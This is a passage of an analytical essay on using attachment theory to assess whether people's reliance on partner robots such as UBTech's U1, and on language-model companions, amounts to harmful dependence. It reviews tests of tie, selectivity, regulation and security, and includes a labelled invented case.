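# Using attachment theory to judge harmful dependence on partner robots and language-model agents

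## Attachment theory and robots that play a partner

The U1 is a life-sized humanoid robot that the Chinese company UBTech launched in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026. It does no housework, and UBTech sells it for company and emotional support. Some owners will presumably treat it as a partner. Attachment theory concerns whom people turn to for safety and what happens when they lose them. It offers a way to judge what kind of bond such an owner has formed and whether that bond is harmful. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby devised the theory for infants and their mothers. Later researchers extended it to adult couples, and others have since tried applying it to pets, gods, possessions and robots.

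### What UBTech is selling

The cheapest model, the U1 Lite, is a torso and costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). The full-body U1 Pro costs 169,800 yuan. The more mobile U1 Ultra costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 for the male, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). Only adults may buy or operate any of them.

Most claims about what the robot can do come from the company itself. UBTech's (2026) launch release describes a language model that recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, a long-term memory system, and a "proactive care engine" that lets the robot respond without a wake word. humanoid.guide's *UBTech prices U1 humanoid companion from about $17,600* reports that the sensors include microphones and cameras in the eyes. In *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, the Hangzhou journalist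 高 (2026) reports UBTech's further claims that in a hug the owner feels the robot's warmth while the robot senses the owner's heartbeat, and that its character grows to fit the owner's preferences. From launch, buyers could talk to the robot in a phone app and start shaping it before the body arrived. 高 found the speech in the demonstration footage fluent but the faces stiff, so the accuracy figure is best read as advertising until someone outside the company has measured it.

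Michael Tam, who runs UBTech's consumer brand UWORLD, went much further than the specification. In *AI love you?*, AFP's video report on the launch, he says the robots can accompany a buyer for a lifetime and calls this "an endless love". He says the robot "will always be loyal to you, and will love you unconditionally".

UBTech has since drawn back, at least in its public statements. On launch day, 财新网's *优必选发布仿生陪伴机器人 称很可能进入乙游赛道* (2026) reported the company as saying that it would very probably enter the market for otome games, which are romance games for women. Chinese social media users then argued about "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends". On 6 July UBTech responded that the U1 was not a boyfriend, a girlfriend or a substitute for a human partner, and that it had no sexual function. This response comes from RFID世界网's *优必选回应仿生机器人伦理与续航问题* (2026), a weak trade source, but the denial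 of a sexual function matches humanoid.guide's earlier report, which added "at least for now". These statements don't settle whether the U1 takes the partner role, meaning that it presents itself as the user's romantic or life partner, because that depends on what the robot says and does in the owner's home.

UBTech has been slow to deliver its robots, though orders came quickly. It had 13,361 orders by launch day and aimed to complete deliveries within the year, according to Reuters' *China's UBTech launches AI-powered lifelike companion robots* (2026). By comparison, it sold 921 full-size humanoids of every kind in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But RFID世界网 notes that buyers had put down a fully refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, so the order count shows interest more than sales.

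UBTech formally began deliveries on 16 September, according to 钛媒体's *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水*. Twelve days later, staff at its online shop told 杨 (2026), a reporter for National Business Daily, that the robot was still on pre-sale and had not shipped (*独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*). UBTech told 杨 that it was delivering in batches, in order of booking, and that a report that the U1 Pro had been delayed to 30 November was wrong. In November the car-dealership group Yongda Auto ordered 400 U1 Pros for about 67.9 million yuan. 中财网's summary of analysts' notes, *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), estimates that this order is 20 to 27% of the most UBTech can deliver in the year. That implies UBTech can deliver at most roughly 1,500 to 2,000 robots, against more than 13,000 orders. The analysts blame a low yield of usable artificial skin, an unsettled supply of motors and a late factory.

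In early December 2026, the oldest U1 in any customer's home is less than three months old, and a fifth or more of the year's robots may go to a car dealer. Evidence about long bonds with machines therefore has to come from other products, such as robot pets and companion apps. The U1 is useful mainly as an example of what a maker now promises.

### The control system Bowlby described

Bowlby combined ethology, the study of animal behaviour, with the theory of control systems, as Khan and Blagrove (2026) explain in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. In his theory, the attachment system works rather like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a setting and runs the boiler until the two agree. The attachment system compares how available a protective figure seems with how much protection the person needs at that moment. If the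 figure seems too far off, or if danger raises the need, the system switches on proximity seeking, which is voluntary effort to stay near or in contact with the figure. An infant might cry or crawl, while an adult might telephone or come home early. Once the person feels safe, the effort stops and attention returns to play or work.

Bowlby first defined the goal of the attachment system as a certain physical distance from the attachment figure, and later as how available the person judged that figure to be. Today the goal is usually understood as felt security, the person's own sense of being safe. This change matters here because a machine can make someone feel safe without being able to protect them.

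The "threats" that activate the attachment system include more than danger. Bowlby's list includes fatigue, illness, pain, hunger, alarm, unfamiliar surroundings, and the attachment figure's absence or failure to respond. Khan and Blagrove point out that a distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone, which is enough to activate the system even when there is no danger. Global Times quotes a user of the Chinese platform RedNote who would gladly buy a U1 if it could give her emotional support, remind her to take her medication and call the emergency services when she fell ill. She wants help with conditions much like those on Bowlby's list.

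The attachment system is inactive while a person feels safe, so hours of contented use reveal little about it. Someone may talk to a robot all evening because it is amusing or because they have nothing better to do. Khan and Blagrove therefore do not infer attachment from engagement or interaction time, however high, and ask for evidence of what the person does when distressed.

### From the Strange Situation to six criteria

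Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, devised the Strange Situation to observe the attachment system switching on and off. This laboratory procedure takes about twenty minutes and is used with infants about a year old. A mother and infant enter an unfamiliar room with toys, and a stranger joins them. The mother leaves and returns twice, and the infant is alone for a few minutes. Each step puts slightly more pressure on the attachment system. Observers record whether the infant explores while the mother is present, how it reacts when she leaves and, above all, what it does when she returns.

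When their mothers returned, infants with a secure attachment went to them, calmed down and went back to the toys. Anxious infants clung and stayed upset. Avoidant infants turned away or kept busy with the toys. Crying when the mother left was a poor guide to attachment by itself, since a secure infant might cry hard and an avoidant one might not cry at all.

Attachment theory describes four markers of attachment. Two are functions of the attachment figure, which is the particular person or thing someone turns to for safety and is distressed to lose. The figure acts as a safe haven by giving comfort when the person is frightened, ill or upset, and as a secure base by giving them enough confidence to explore, work and meet others. The other two are behaviours of the attached person: proximity seeking, and separation distress, which is protest, searching or grief when the figure becomes unavailable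 against the person's will. In *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rabb, Law and colleagues treat the functions as what allows a bond to form and the behaviours as the evidence that it has formed.

Rabb and colleagues review research that finds all four markers of attachment in pet owners: they like to be near the animal, take comfort from it in bad times, pursue other activities with more confidence because of it, and mourn it when it dies. The third marker, the secure base, is the least obvious and possibly the most telling for a partner robot, because a good attachment should lead a person to leave the house more often.

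The two behaviours are not enough to identify an attachment, since people also miss friends and want to be near them without looking to them for protection. Ainsworth dealt with this in 1989 by placing attachments within a wider class of affectional bonds, which are lasting, specific and emotionally important ties that need not provide security. Khan and Blagrove's summary lists five criteria for an affectional bond.

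1. The bond persists.
2. It is to a specific figure, and no other figure will do instead.
3. It is emotionally significant.
4. The person wishes to stay near the figure or in contact with it.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

It becomes an attachment only if it also meets a sixth criterion, that the person seeks security and comfort from the figure and can move away from it to explore.

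The usual example is a mother's bond with her baby. She would be devastated to lose the child and no other baby would do, but she does not look to the child for protection. Her bond is therefore affectional, while the baby's bond with her is an attachment. Similarly, an owner can want a robot close by, refuse a replacement and grieve when it breaks without being attached to it in Ainsworth's sense. Proximity seeking and separation distress both belong to the first five criteria, and the owner meets the sixth only by using the robot as a safe haven and secure base.

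Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the four markers of attachment. Rabb and colleagues place human ties to people, pets, objects and robots on one spectrum. Weak attachments show few of the markers, or faint traces of all four, and strong attachments show all four to a high degree. Khan and Blagrove object that the markers do not rise and fall together, so a single score can hide the absence of the one that defines attachment. Their objection seems right for judging harm. An owner who is very fond of a robot and shows it off to visitors could get the same total as one who cannot get through a panic attack without it, though the two need quite different things.

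The six criteria don't require an attachment figure to be human or to have a body. Granqvist and colleagues, whose work Khan and Blagrove take as a precedent, argued criterion by criterion that believers' relationships with God qualify as attachments. Robots should be judged the same way, with the criteria unchanged. A robot's resemblance to a person doesn't establish whether people will attach to it as they do to a person.

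### Anxiety, avoidance and the ranking of figures

People differ in how they use their attachment figures. Bowlby thought that early experience leaves a person with working models, which are expectations about whether others will come when needed and whether one deserves their help. Research on adults describes insecure patterns along two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is fear of losing the figure, and it shows in frequent checking, requests for reassurance and anger at small absences. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness, and people high in it keep others at a distance and cope alone. Secure people are low on both dimensions, and some people are high on both.

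Pet owners vary along the same dimensions. Anxious owners worry that something will happen to the animal and resent it when the animal goes to someone else. Avoidant owners keep the animal at a distance and don't turn to it when upset. According to Rabb and colleagues, owners' patterns with pets correlate moderately with their patterns with people, so a person's history with other people is an imperfect guide to how they will treat a non-human figure.

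A score for anxiety or avoidance describes a person's habits, not their attachment to a particular robot, and Khan and Blagrove complain that research on robots often confuses the two. The dimensions do suggest who might find the U1's promises attractive. A companion that cannot leave would appeal to someone who fears being left. A RedNote user quoted by Global Times wrote, "A companion that will never betray you or abandon you is worth the price," though one sentence on social media does not measure her attachment anxiety. Someone high in avoidance might like a partner that asks for nothing. Some experimental evidence supports the guess about anxiety, though it concerns ordinary objects. When Keefer and colleagues prompted people to think about how unreliable those close to them could be, the participants scored higher on a measure of attachment to objects. The researchers' explanation was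 that objects are always there.

Most people have several attachment figures and prefer some to others. A child in pain wants one parent before the other and will accept an aunt if neither is home. Adults have a similar ranking, which researchers reconstruct by asking whom they would go to first in trouble and whom they would find it hardest to be away from. Animals can rank high too. Khan and Blagrove cite evidence that people often seek closeness to a pet as strongly as to a father or a sibling. So a robot's presence in the ranking is not necessarily a concern. An assessor should care more about how high it ranks and whether the owner still turns to the people below it.

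### Why a partner is a special case

In 1987 the American psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver proposed that romantic love is an attachment process. They and Debra Zeifman later developed an account in which an adult pair bond combines attachment with two other systems, caregiving and sex, each of which can operate without it. The caregiving system motivates a person to protect and comfort someone who seems to be in need. Unlike an infant and parent, adult partners take turns protecting each other, and may switch roles several times in a difficult week.

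A partnership also changes the ranking of attachment figures. Parents rank highest through childhood. Adolescents first want to spend their time with friends and romantic partners, then begin to take their troubles to them, and only later use one of them as a secure base. Hazan and Zeifman estimated that a couple needs around two years to show all four markers. By then the partner usually ranks first, and the parents rank lower but are still attachment figures. If bonds with machines took as long to form, which nobody has shown, no U1 owner could be fully attached to the robot before the autumn of 2028, although the phone app gave early buyers an eleven-week head start.

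The partner role therefore implies a stronger claim to attachment than the roles of other home robots. A floor-cleaning robot's role implies no such claim, although Khan and Blagrove note that owners of robotic vacuum cleaners give them names and genders. A robot pet appeals first to the caregiving system. Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, acts as if it needs or appreciates care, and comforts the person who looks after it. A robot partner is presented as the person's highest-ranked attachment figure, and Tam's promises of permanence, loyalty and love in return closely match that position.

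The U1 could fill only part of a partner's role. UBTech disclaims the sexual part. The owner's caregiving system has little real need to respond to, since the robot cannot be hurt and needs nothing from its owner. That leaves attachment, which the hardware limits. The 169,800-yuan U1 Pro stays where someone has put it because, as 中财网 notes, it does not walk on its own. 财新网 reports that it runs for a little over four hours on a charge. The owner has to do all the proximity seeking, which makes that behavior easy to observe. The robot is also limited as a safe haven, because it cannot come to an owner who has fallen in the bathroom.

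UBTech's donation plan takes the claim further than any product it sells. In 2026 the company plans to give away 100 robots that recreate the faces and voices of designated individuals. It wants to help older people living alone, among others, and children growing up apart from one or both parents, although it sells the U1 only to adults. An ordinary U1 would need months or years to gain a place in its owner's ranking of attachment figures, whereas a robot with the face and voice of a lost husband resembles someone who already had a place there.

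### The assessor's question

An assessor, such as a clinician, regulator or product-safety reviewer, has to decide whether a person's reliance on a machine is causing dependence harm, meaning a loss of health, relationships or freedom of action, and if so, what should change. Attachment alone does not show harm, because healthy people also rely on their attachment figures.

The order of the steps matters. The assessor first establishes that the owner is attached to this particular robot, since a person who would be as happy with any other unit has either a different problem or no problem. The assessor then tests whether the robot gives comfort under stress and whether it leaves the owner more able to manage without it. Distress when the robot goes away comes third because grief, withdrawal of a useful aid and annoyance look alike without the earlier tests. Finally, the assessor can judge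 whether the dependence is harmful, taking into account that the robot has nothing at stake in the relationship.

Some companions have no body. A language-model agent is a system that runs on a language model and converses with the user, and it may also remember the user or act on their behalf. It can play the role of a partner through a phone, as the U1's own app does. Several of the tests need changing before anyone can apply them to such agents. Decisions about remedies come last, because taking away a machine that someone relies on for safety can itself do harm.

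## Establishing that an owner is attached to this robot

Robotics researchers have used the word "attachment" for liking a robot, trusting it, talking to it a lot and being sorry to lose it. None of these shows that the owner depends on the robot for safety. In September 2026 Khan and Blagrove proposed a stricter procedure of four questions, which an assessor applies to one person and one machine.

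1. Is there a tie? It has to last, matter to the owner, involve contact that the owner chooses, and cause distress when something interrupts it.
2. Is the tie selective? The owner has to prefer this robot to a matched alternative of the same kind.
3. What does the robot regulate in the owner's body? It might, for example, speed recovery from stress.
4. Does the robot provide security? The owner has to seek it out when frightened or unwell, and explore more freely when it is available.

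The questions about the tie, selectivity and security come from Ainsworth's six criteria. The question about regulation comes from biology, where researchers study how one particular partner's presence calms an animal's body.

To count as an attachment, the relationship must meet the criteria of tie, selectivity and security. If it meets the criteria of tie, selectivity and regulation, it is what Khan and Blagrove call an affective social bond. Neither is a weaker form of the other. An owner whose pulse slows every evening beside her robot, but who phones her brother whenever something goes wrong, would have a bond with the robot without being attached to it.

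Incomplete evidence leads to one of four other classifications.

| Classification | What the assessor has established |
|---|---|
| Attachment | Tie, selectivity and security |
| Affective social bond | Tie, selectivity and regulation |
| Affiliative preference | Tie and selectivity |
| Affectional tie | Tie only |
| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the body, with no evidence that it depends on this robot |
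| No relationship to classify | No tie, usually because the encounter was too short to show one |

Ainsworth's affectional bond requires a specific figure, so it corresponds here to an affiliative preference, not to an affectional tie, despite the similar name.

The assessor can mark the tie, selectivity and security each as "met", "not met" or "not tested". Suppose one owner ignored her robot throughout a panic attack, and nobody has ever observed a second owner in distress. Neither case shows that the robot is a safe haven, but only the first gives a reason to doubt it. If the assessor recorded both as "no", a manufacturer could present missing research as proof that its customers don't get attached. The assessor must also leave security as "not tested" until selectivity is established, because if any robot could comfort the owner, that comfort doesn't show attachment to this one.

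### Evidence of a tie

The assessor can establish a tie from observation and records, without an experiment, but all four marks have to be present.

Persistence means that the relationship outlasts the novelty of the robot. Novelty drives much of the early use of a home robot, and interest usually declines after a few weeks, so Khan and Blagrove treat a few weeks as the minimum. The first U1 owners have passed that minimum, at about eleven weeks, but this shows only that the robot is no longer new to them, since adult couples take far longer to develop all four markers of attachment. The best evidence of persistence comes from Zhao and McEwen, who went back to 19 families four years after a 180-day trial of a robot and found that 18 still had the same unit. Because a family can keep a robot without using it, they also recorded where it was and what condition it was in.

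Contact has to be voluntary, and the assessor needs a record of it. Heavy use of a device that someone needs for other reasons, such as a phone, doesn't count. Mitchell and Jeon's review of research on attachment to robots, *Exploring Emotional Connections*, describes a study in which Takada and colleagues compared activity logs with questionnaire answers from 259 owners of the Lovot, a home robot. Owners' behaviour in the logs correlated with how bonded they said they were, and hugging looked like the most promising measure. The U1's "proactive care engine" starts conversations by itself, so an assessor using its logs would have to count only the conversations the owner started.

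Distress has to be observed after a real interruption, such as a repair or an outage. Asking owners how they would feel if the robot disappeared is not enough. Emotional significance is the easiest mark to establish because it requires only one question to the owner.

### Whether another robot would do

Time spent with a robot does not show selectivity. In the first long-term study of how infants become attached, infants did not always choose the person who did most of their daily care. An owner with only one robot has had no chance to choose it over another, however many hours they spend together.

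Khan and Blagrove adapt a test from animal research in which researchers place an animal between its familiar partner and a stranger, leave it free to go to either, and time how long it spends beside each. A robot's owner would get a similar choice over several sessions between their own unit and another, ideally a physically identical one. The robots have to match closely because, if the other one is slower or looks different, the owner may just be choosing the better machine.

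A technician can copy a robot or move its memories into another body, which nobody can do with an animal. This makes a further test possible. In the substitution test, the owner may choose among four versions of the robot: the original with its shared history, the original with that history erased, an identical unit with the history copied in, and an identical unit with no history. The choices show whether the owner values the original body, the shared history, or both.

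| What the owner prefers | What the owner values |
|---|---|
| The original with its history, over every other version | This robot and its past |
| The original, with or without its history | The familiar body |
| Either unit, provided it has the history | The character and its memories |
| No version in particular | Any robot of this model, or none |

Khan and Blagrove count the owner as selective only if the owner still prefers the original after the other unit has received the original's history. Two identical robots with the same memories will behave alike, so the owner has to know which is which. The test then measures how much the owner cares about having the original robot, in the same way as asking a widow to swap her wedding ring for a perfect copy.

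This rule is too narrow for a product like the U1, whose buyers could start shaping its character in a phone app before they had the body. An owner who would happily accept the same character in a new body counts as unselective under this rule, yet could be devastated if UBTech deleted the character. Khan and Blagrove themselves cite users of companion apps who felt they had lost a particular individual after an update changed the companion's personality. An assessor should record whether the owner is selective about the body, the character or both.

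Nobody has run the full test, but owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, went through something close to it by accident. Sony sold the dogs from 1999 to 2006 and stopped maintaining them in March 2014, according to Discover's *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*. Owners turned to A-Fun, a repair firm that employs former Sony technicians. None of its staff had worked on AIBO, and they had no parts or plans, so the first repair took four months. By the time nippon.com published *Japan's Robots*, the firm had repaired 400 dogs. Crowe, retelling a Japan Times story, quotes an owner called Mori who wrote to a former Sony worker on the dog's behalf, asking whether it had to die because it could not walk. A-Fun repaired it in two months.

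These owners paid and waited to keep their own robot when they could have bought a newer one, which is better evidence of selectivity than any questionnaire answer. But a newer model is not a matched alternative, and some owners may just have preferred the old design. A-Fun also got its parts by dismantling other robots, so some owners presumably took home a dog with parts from others. They seem to have cared more about continuity than about the original components.

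Repairs could provide similar evidence about partner robots. For *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed owners and the companies that build and repair robots. Owners worried about their robots becoming obsolete, and companies offered repair and reuse and helped owners let go of robots they could no longer use. An assessor could ask such a company whether the owner had turned down a replacement.

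Bomb-disposal crews are a useful comparison because they have no obvious reason to treat a machine as a companion. When Carpenter interviewed operators, they described naming their robots, giving them personalities and being upset when one was destroyed. Some refused a functionally identical replacement and asked for their own unit back, repaired. Rabb and colleagues cite a journalist's account of a visibly upset explosives technician who insisted that "he did not want a new robot". These reports come closer to a matched comparison than the AIBO repairs do. Still, the operators were recalling past events, and a technician whose life depends on a robot may put more trust in one whose quirks he knows. Khan and Blagrove class the crews' relationships as affectional ties, one step below the affiliative preference they attribute to the AIBO owners.

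### What the robot does to the owner's body

Designers can easily produce signs of selectivity. A robot that remembers its owner's name and last week's argument will seem like a particular individual, and an owner who reports feeling connected to it may be responding to that design. Khan and Blagrove therefore want physical evidence as well before they call a relationship a bond.

They list several effects that a partner can have on the body. Some appear only under strain, such as faster recovery from stress or reduced pain. Others are continuous: two partners' movements, speech or heartbeats may synchronize, and one partner's presence may steady the other's temperature and sleep. They also list distress at separation and resistance to sharing the partner. One effect is enough to establish a bond if it depends on this particular robot, and having several does not make the bond stronger.

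An assessor might look for an effect on stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of judges. Researchers measure the stress hormone cortisol in saliva before and after the test. Wearable sensors for skin conductance and heart rate are a cheaper substitute. The owner would take the test with their own robot, with the matched alternative and alone, on separate occasions.

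The matched alternative matters because a robot may calm almost anyone. Imamura and colleagues found that cortisol fell in people who touched a companion robot, whether or not they owned one. In a care home, Wada and Shibata found healthier levels of stress hormones in residents' urine during the first month with two Paro seals, but the residents shared the robots and there was no control group. Moyle and colleagues later compared Paro with usual care and with a Paro whose robotic features were disabled. The disabled Paro was the right kind of control, but they measured behaviour and mood, not physiology. Nobody has yet shown that a person's own robot calms them in a way that an identical one would not.

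Synchrony is also easy to mistake for attachment. Strangers fall into step with each other, and a user can follow a robot's fixed rhythm as they would a metronome's. Riddoch (2021), in *Human—Robot Companionship*, programmed lights in a robot's shoulders to flash in or out of time with a participant's heartbeat. Matching the heartbeat had no positive effect on how participants treated the robot. Even if UBTech's U1 can sense its owner's heartbeat in a hug, as the company claims, that doesn't show that the robot can steady it.

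Khan and Blagrove are inconsistent about how much evidence they need. They say the robot's effect has to be measured against a matched alternative, but in their sample report they credit a robot with an affective social bond even though researchers had compared having the robot only with not having it. An assessor should follow the stricter rule, because a comparison with no robot can't show whether this particular robot calms its owner or any robot would.

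### What the procedure found in published research

Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to 16 entries from the research literature, one of which combines two studies. None qualified as an attachment or an affective social bond.

| Classification | Entries |
|---|---|
| No relationship to classify | 7 |
| Affectional tie | 5 |
| Non-specific regulation | 3 |
| Affiliative preference | 1 |

The AIBO owners are the only case classified as an affiliative preference. Khan and Blagrove were lenient, asking only whether researchers had relevant evidence on each question, not whether the study design met their full standard. They also chose the studies as a representative sample instead of searching systematically, so the numbers don't show how common each kind of relationship is.

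Some researchers made strong claims from little evidence. Salek Shahrezaie and colleagues wrote of "bonding" after 16 people heard a robot give two speeches of under three minutes each and rated one statement about feeling a bond. Belpaeme and colleagues put "social bonds" in a title, though they measured closeness with a single question and only 13 of 19 children completed all three sessions. The study by Tanaka and colleagues is harder to judge because they watched toddlers with a robot for 45 sessions over five months. Khan and Blagrove put it under "no relationship to classify" because nobody had assessed the children's distress at separation or how much the robot mattered to them.

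That label is misleading because it makes missing evidence look like a finding that there was no relationship, which is the confusion "not tested" is supposed to prevent. Khan and Blagrove also apply their rule unevenly. They count Zhao and McEwen's families as having an affectional tie, although nothing interrupted the families' time with the robot, so nobody could have observed distress. The same is true of a study of robotic vacuum cleaners. Strictly, neither study shows all four marks of a tie.

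The table shows no attachments mostly because nobody tested for them, so it would be a mistake to tell a worried family that researchers have found people do not become attached to robots.

Mitchell and Jeon's review supports the same conclusion. From 3,772 search results covering 2009 to 2024, they selected 30 studies of emotional bonds with robots. Researchers used subjective measures in all 30 and added objective ones in nine. Sixteen of the studies were completed within a day, which is too short to establish a tie, whatever the researchers measured. The questionnaires included a scale of romantic love, part of a scale for rapport between customers and employees, scales for bonds with pets, and one for attachment to consumer products. In eight studies, researchers used their own measures or unvalidated ones.

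Khan and Blagrove quote Mitchell and Jeon as concluding that these instruments "do not measure attachment directly". In Mitchell and Jeon's review, that remark applies only to ratings of traits such as warmth and cuddliness, used in four studies. The broader criticism is still valid, because Mitchell and Jeon also complain that existing measures often ignore whether the robot is a safe haven or secure base.

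They also found that scores tended to rise when people spent longer with a robot, when it had a distinct identity and when it communicated well. Most of the scores measured liking, closeness or rapport, so these findings are better read as showing what makes a robot likeable than what makes people attached to it. Mitchell and Jeon also warn that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

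Part of the confusion comes from product design. In *Emotional Design* (2004), Don Norman described attachment to an object as the sum of a person's emotional episodes with it, and many robotics researchers adopted his definition, which is broad enough to include attachment to a kettle. In *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues traced how the definition had spread. According to Khan and Blagrove, the team concluded that "attachment" should refer only to relationships with all four markers. The team thought no existing relationship with a robot met that standard. They also thought attachment might make robots more effective and their users happier, but warned of one-sided bonds, deception and influence that the user does not notice.

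### Whether attachment comes in degrees

The four researchers who reached that strict conclusion also made the best-known case for a looser one, Rabb and colleagues' spectrum from weak to strong attachment. They would let other researchers use "attachment" for the whole spectrum as long as those researchers say which end they mean.

Rabb and colleagues break the two functions of an attachment figure into parts. A secure base may meet physical needs, provide knowledge, connect the person with others and be reliably available. A safe haven may soothe physical or emotional distress. A figure that does more of these things, and does them better, can support a stronger attachment. They found hardly any strong attachments in research on robots. Paro came closest because it was always there, comforted people and brought care-home residents together, but it met no physical or intellectual needs,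 and residents showed little separation distress. The Roomba vacuum cleaner cleaned the floor and gave its owners something to discuss online, but it was not a safe haven.

They also distinguish potential from actual attachment. A robot's abilities limit how strong an attachment it could support, but only its owner's behaviour shows whether one has formed. A regulator could use this distinction to examine a product's potential for attachment before anyone has lived with it.

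Mitchell and Jeon give the best defence of treating attachment as a spectrum. Most ties between people and robots are weak, so a definition that admits only the strongest would leave researchers with almost nothing to study. Weak ties still affect how people use a robot and how satisfied they are with it. Different products may also call for different degrees of attachment, with a therapeutic robot needing a closer bond than a household one. One could add that attachments take time to form, so an assessor who can only answer yes or no might see no change for months while an owner is steadily becoming attached.

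Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties deserve study but think these ties need their own names, so the procedure has six classifications. They also cite evidence from human relationships against using a single score. Adults get security from a distinct group of people, but find intimacy and confide in others across a wider range of close relationships. Adolescents also describe friends they turn to for security differently from friends whose company they only enjoy.

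That reply is convincing about kinds of relationship but less so about degrees of attachment. Under the procedure, an owner who turns to her robot in real distress once a month and one who does so every night could both count as "attached", but an assessor would want to distinguish them. The sensible compromise is to record how often and how strongly the owner shows each marker, without combining the markers into one score.

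Rabb and colleagues also suggest that weak attachments would probably not raise the ethical concerns that strong ones do. That assumption seems unsafe. An owner who never goes to the robot for comfort, but has come to need it nearby to sleep, would be near the weak end of their spectrum and might still suffer when it broke.

### What questionnaires can add

An assessor with an hour and no laboratory will probably use a questionnaire. No questionnaire can establish an attachment, but some are more useful than others.

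On the WHOTO, owners name whom they turn to, so it can show where a robot ranks among their attachment figures. Of the questionnaires here, it comes closest to addressing the question about security. If an owner names the robot first, the assessor has good reason to test whether it serves as a safe haven. The WHOTO doesn't show whether the owner actually goes to the robot when upset, or whether any other robot would do as well.

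The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale measures attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI. Like any measure of anxiety or avoidance, it can't show that an owner is attached, though it may help explain the owner's behaviour once the assessor knows that they are. The same limit applies to the human relationships scale that Yamazaki and colleagues adapted and gave to 13 older people who lived with a small humanoid robot called RoBoHoN. According to Mitchell and Jeon, the participants were less avoidant towards robots than towards people. They evidently kept less distance from the robot, but that doesn't show they went to it for safety.

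Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) and Cheng and Yu (2026) each published a questionnaire called the AI Attachment Scale. Khan and Blagrove point out that the two have no factor structure in common, meaning their items group into different underlying dimensions. A high score on one is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the other, and any report that cites "the AI Attachment Scale" needs to specify which one. Cheng and Yu's version has relevant items about a secure base, but they measure how far people agree with statements about themselves. Someone can sincerely believe that a robot has made her more confident even though she leaves the house less than she used to.

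Khan and Blagrove warn that repeatedly asking people about their relationship with a robot may encourage them to put into words, and then strengthen, a commitment they might not otherwise have made. An assessor should therefore probably use one questionnaire early on and get the rest of the evidence from records and behaviour.

### A seven-month case

In this invented case, Wen is 52, lives alone and works nights as a hospital porter. She has had a full-size partner robot for seven months, and her sister has asked a psychologist to find out whether Wen is attached to it.

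Wen started a conversation with the robot on 171 of the 212 days in its log, about as often in the last two months as in the second month. The robot does no other job for her. In the fifth month a motor failed, and the shop kept the robot for nine days. She rang the shop on seven of those days and slept badly while it was away. She says the robot matters to her a great deal.

While Wen's robot was being repaired, the shop lent her an identical unit with her robot's memories copied in, and she used it only twice. The psychologist gives this little weight, since people may hold back from something they will have to return. She therefore has both units placed in Wen's living room for six evenings, with the same history. Wen knows which one is hers and spends 81% of her contact time with it.

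The psychologist then gives Wen a timed arithmetic task on several days and measures her skin conductance. After the task, her skin conductance takes about seven minutes to settle when she is alone and about four when she is with either robot. The report reads as follows.

- Q1, is there a tie? Met. Seven months at home; owner-initiated contact logged; distress recorded during a nine-day repair; significance self-reported.
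- Q2, is it selective? Met. Preferred her own unit to an identical one with the same history over six evenings.
- Q3, what does the robot regulate? Faster recovery from stress with a robot than alone; no difference found between the two units. Other effects not tested.
- Q4, does it provide security? Not tested.
- Status: affiliative preference.

If the psychologist had compared only "robot" with "no robot", as in Khan and Blagrove's sample report, she would have recorded an affective social bond. Testing a second robot changed the result. A few sessions with one person could easily miss a small difference. But on this evidence, a replacement would calm Wen after a hard task as well as her own robot does, though it would not make up for losing the one she prefers.

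The psychologist can't tell the sister whether Wen is attached to the robot until she knows what Wen does when frightened or ill, and whether having the robot at home makes Wen more willing to go out.

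## Testing whether the robot gives comfort and supports independence

Wen's psychologist needs separate tests for her two remaining questions, whether the robot comforts Wen and whether it supports her independence. The robot might comfort Wen after every bad shift but do nothing to help her leave the flat. It might even make her more likely to stay in, because she gets that comfort at home.

Khan and Blagrove combine the results for comfort and independence under security. But an assessor judging harm should record them separately, because an owner whose robot comforts her without making her more independent needs different help from one whose robot does neither.

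### Comfort the owner goes looking for

A safe haven is the particular figure someone goes to because they are distressed. Many other things can calm a frightened person, including a hot bath, a sedative and a television left on in the next room, so Khan and Blagrove make seeking the main outcome of their test and treat calming as secondary.

This rule is stricter than the one in *Towards Operationalizing Social Bonding in Human-Robot Dyads* (2023), which describes the safe haven as one part of social buffering, the tendency of company to reduce the body's response to stress. That paper recommends physiological measurements over questionnaires because questionnaires rely on people's memory of how much a robot calmed them. This criticism is sound, but neither questionnaires nor heart monitors can show that anyone sought the robot out.

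The owner must also prefer comfort from this robot to comfort from a matched alternative. In Imamura and colleagues' experiment on touch and cortisol, *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, owners brought their own Lovots and non-owners used one that the researchers supplied. To test whether the particular robot mattered, the researchers would have had to give some owners an unfamiliar Lovot.

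An assessor cannot assume that every robot will calm people. Burns and Kazdin (2021) gave 70 children aged 7 to 10 the children's version of the Trier Social Stress Test, with a robot present for only some of them. They had predicted that the robot would reduce the stress the children reported, but found no such effect.

Khan and Blagrove model their safe-haven test on work by Gácsi and colleagues, who had a stranger approach pet dogs in a threatening way. The dogs' hearts reacted less when their owners were there. In the robot version, the person faces something stressful three times, once with their own robot available, once with a matched robot, and once with no robot. Sensors record heart activity and skin conductance throughout, and the researchers watch whether the person turns to the robot or moves towards it when the stress begins. The session without a robot shows whether the stress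 was strong enough to activate the attachment system.

Frightening people on purpose is hard to justify, especially if they are frail. Khan and Blagrove suggest using stress that would happen anyway. Beran and colleagues did this with children having flu vaccinations, randomly varying whether a humanoid robot was available.

With a U1, the assessor would also need to switch off the "proactive care engine", or the robot might offer comfort before the owner had sought any. The owner should have a phone within reach, because if she had nobody else to turn to, the assessor would learn little from her going to the robot about where it ranks among her attachment figures.

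### Children separated from their mothers

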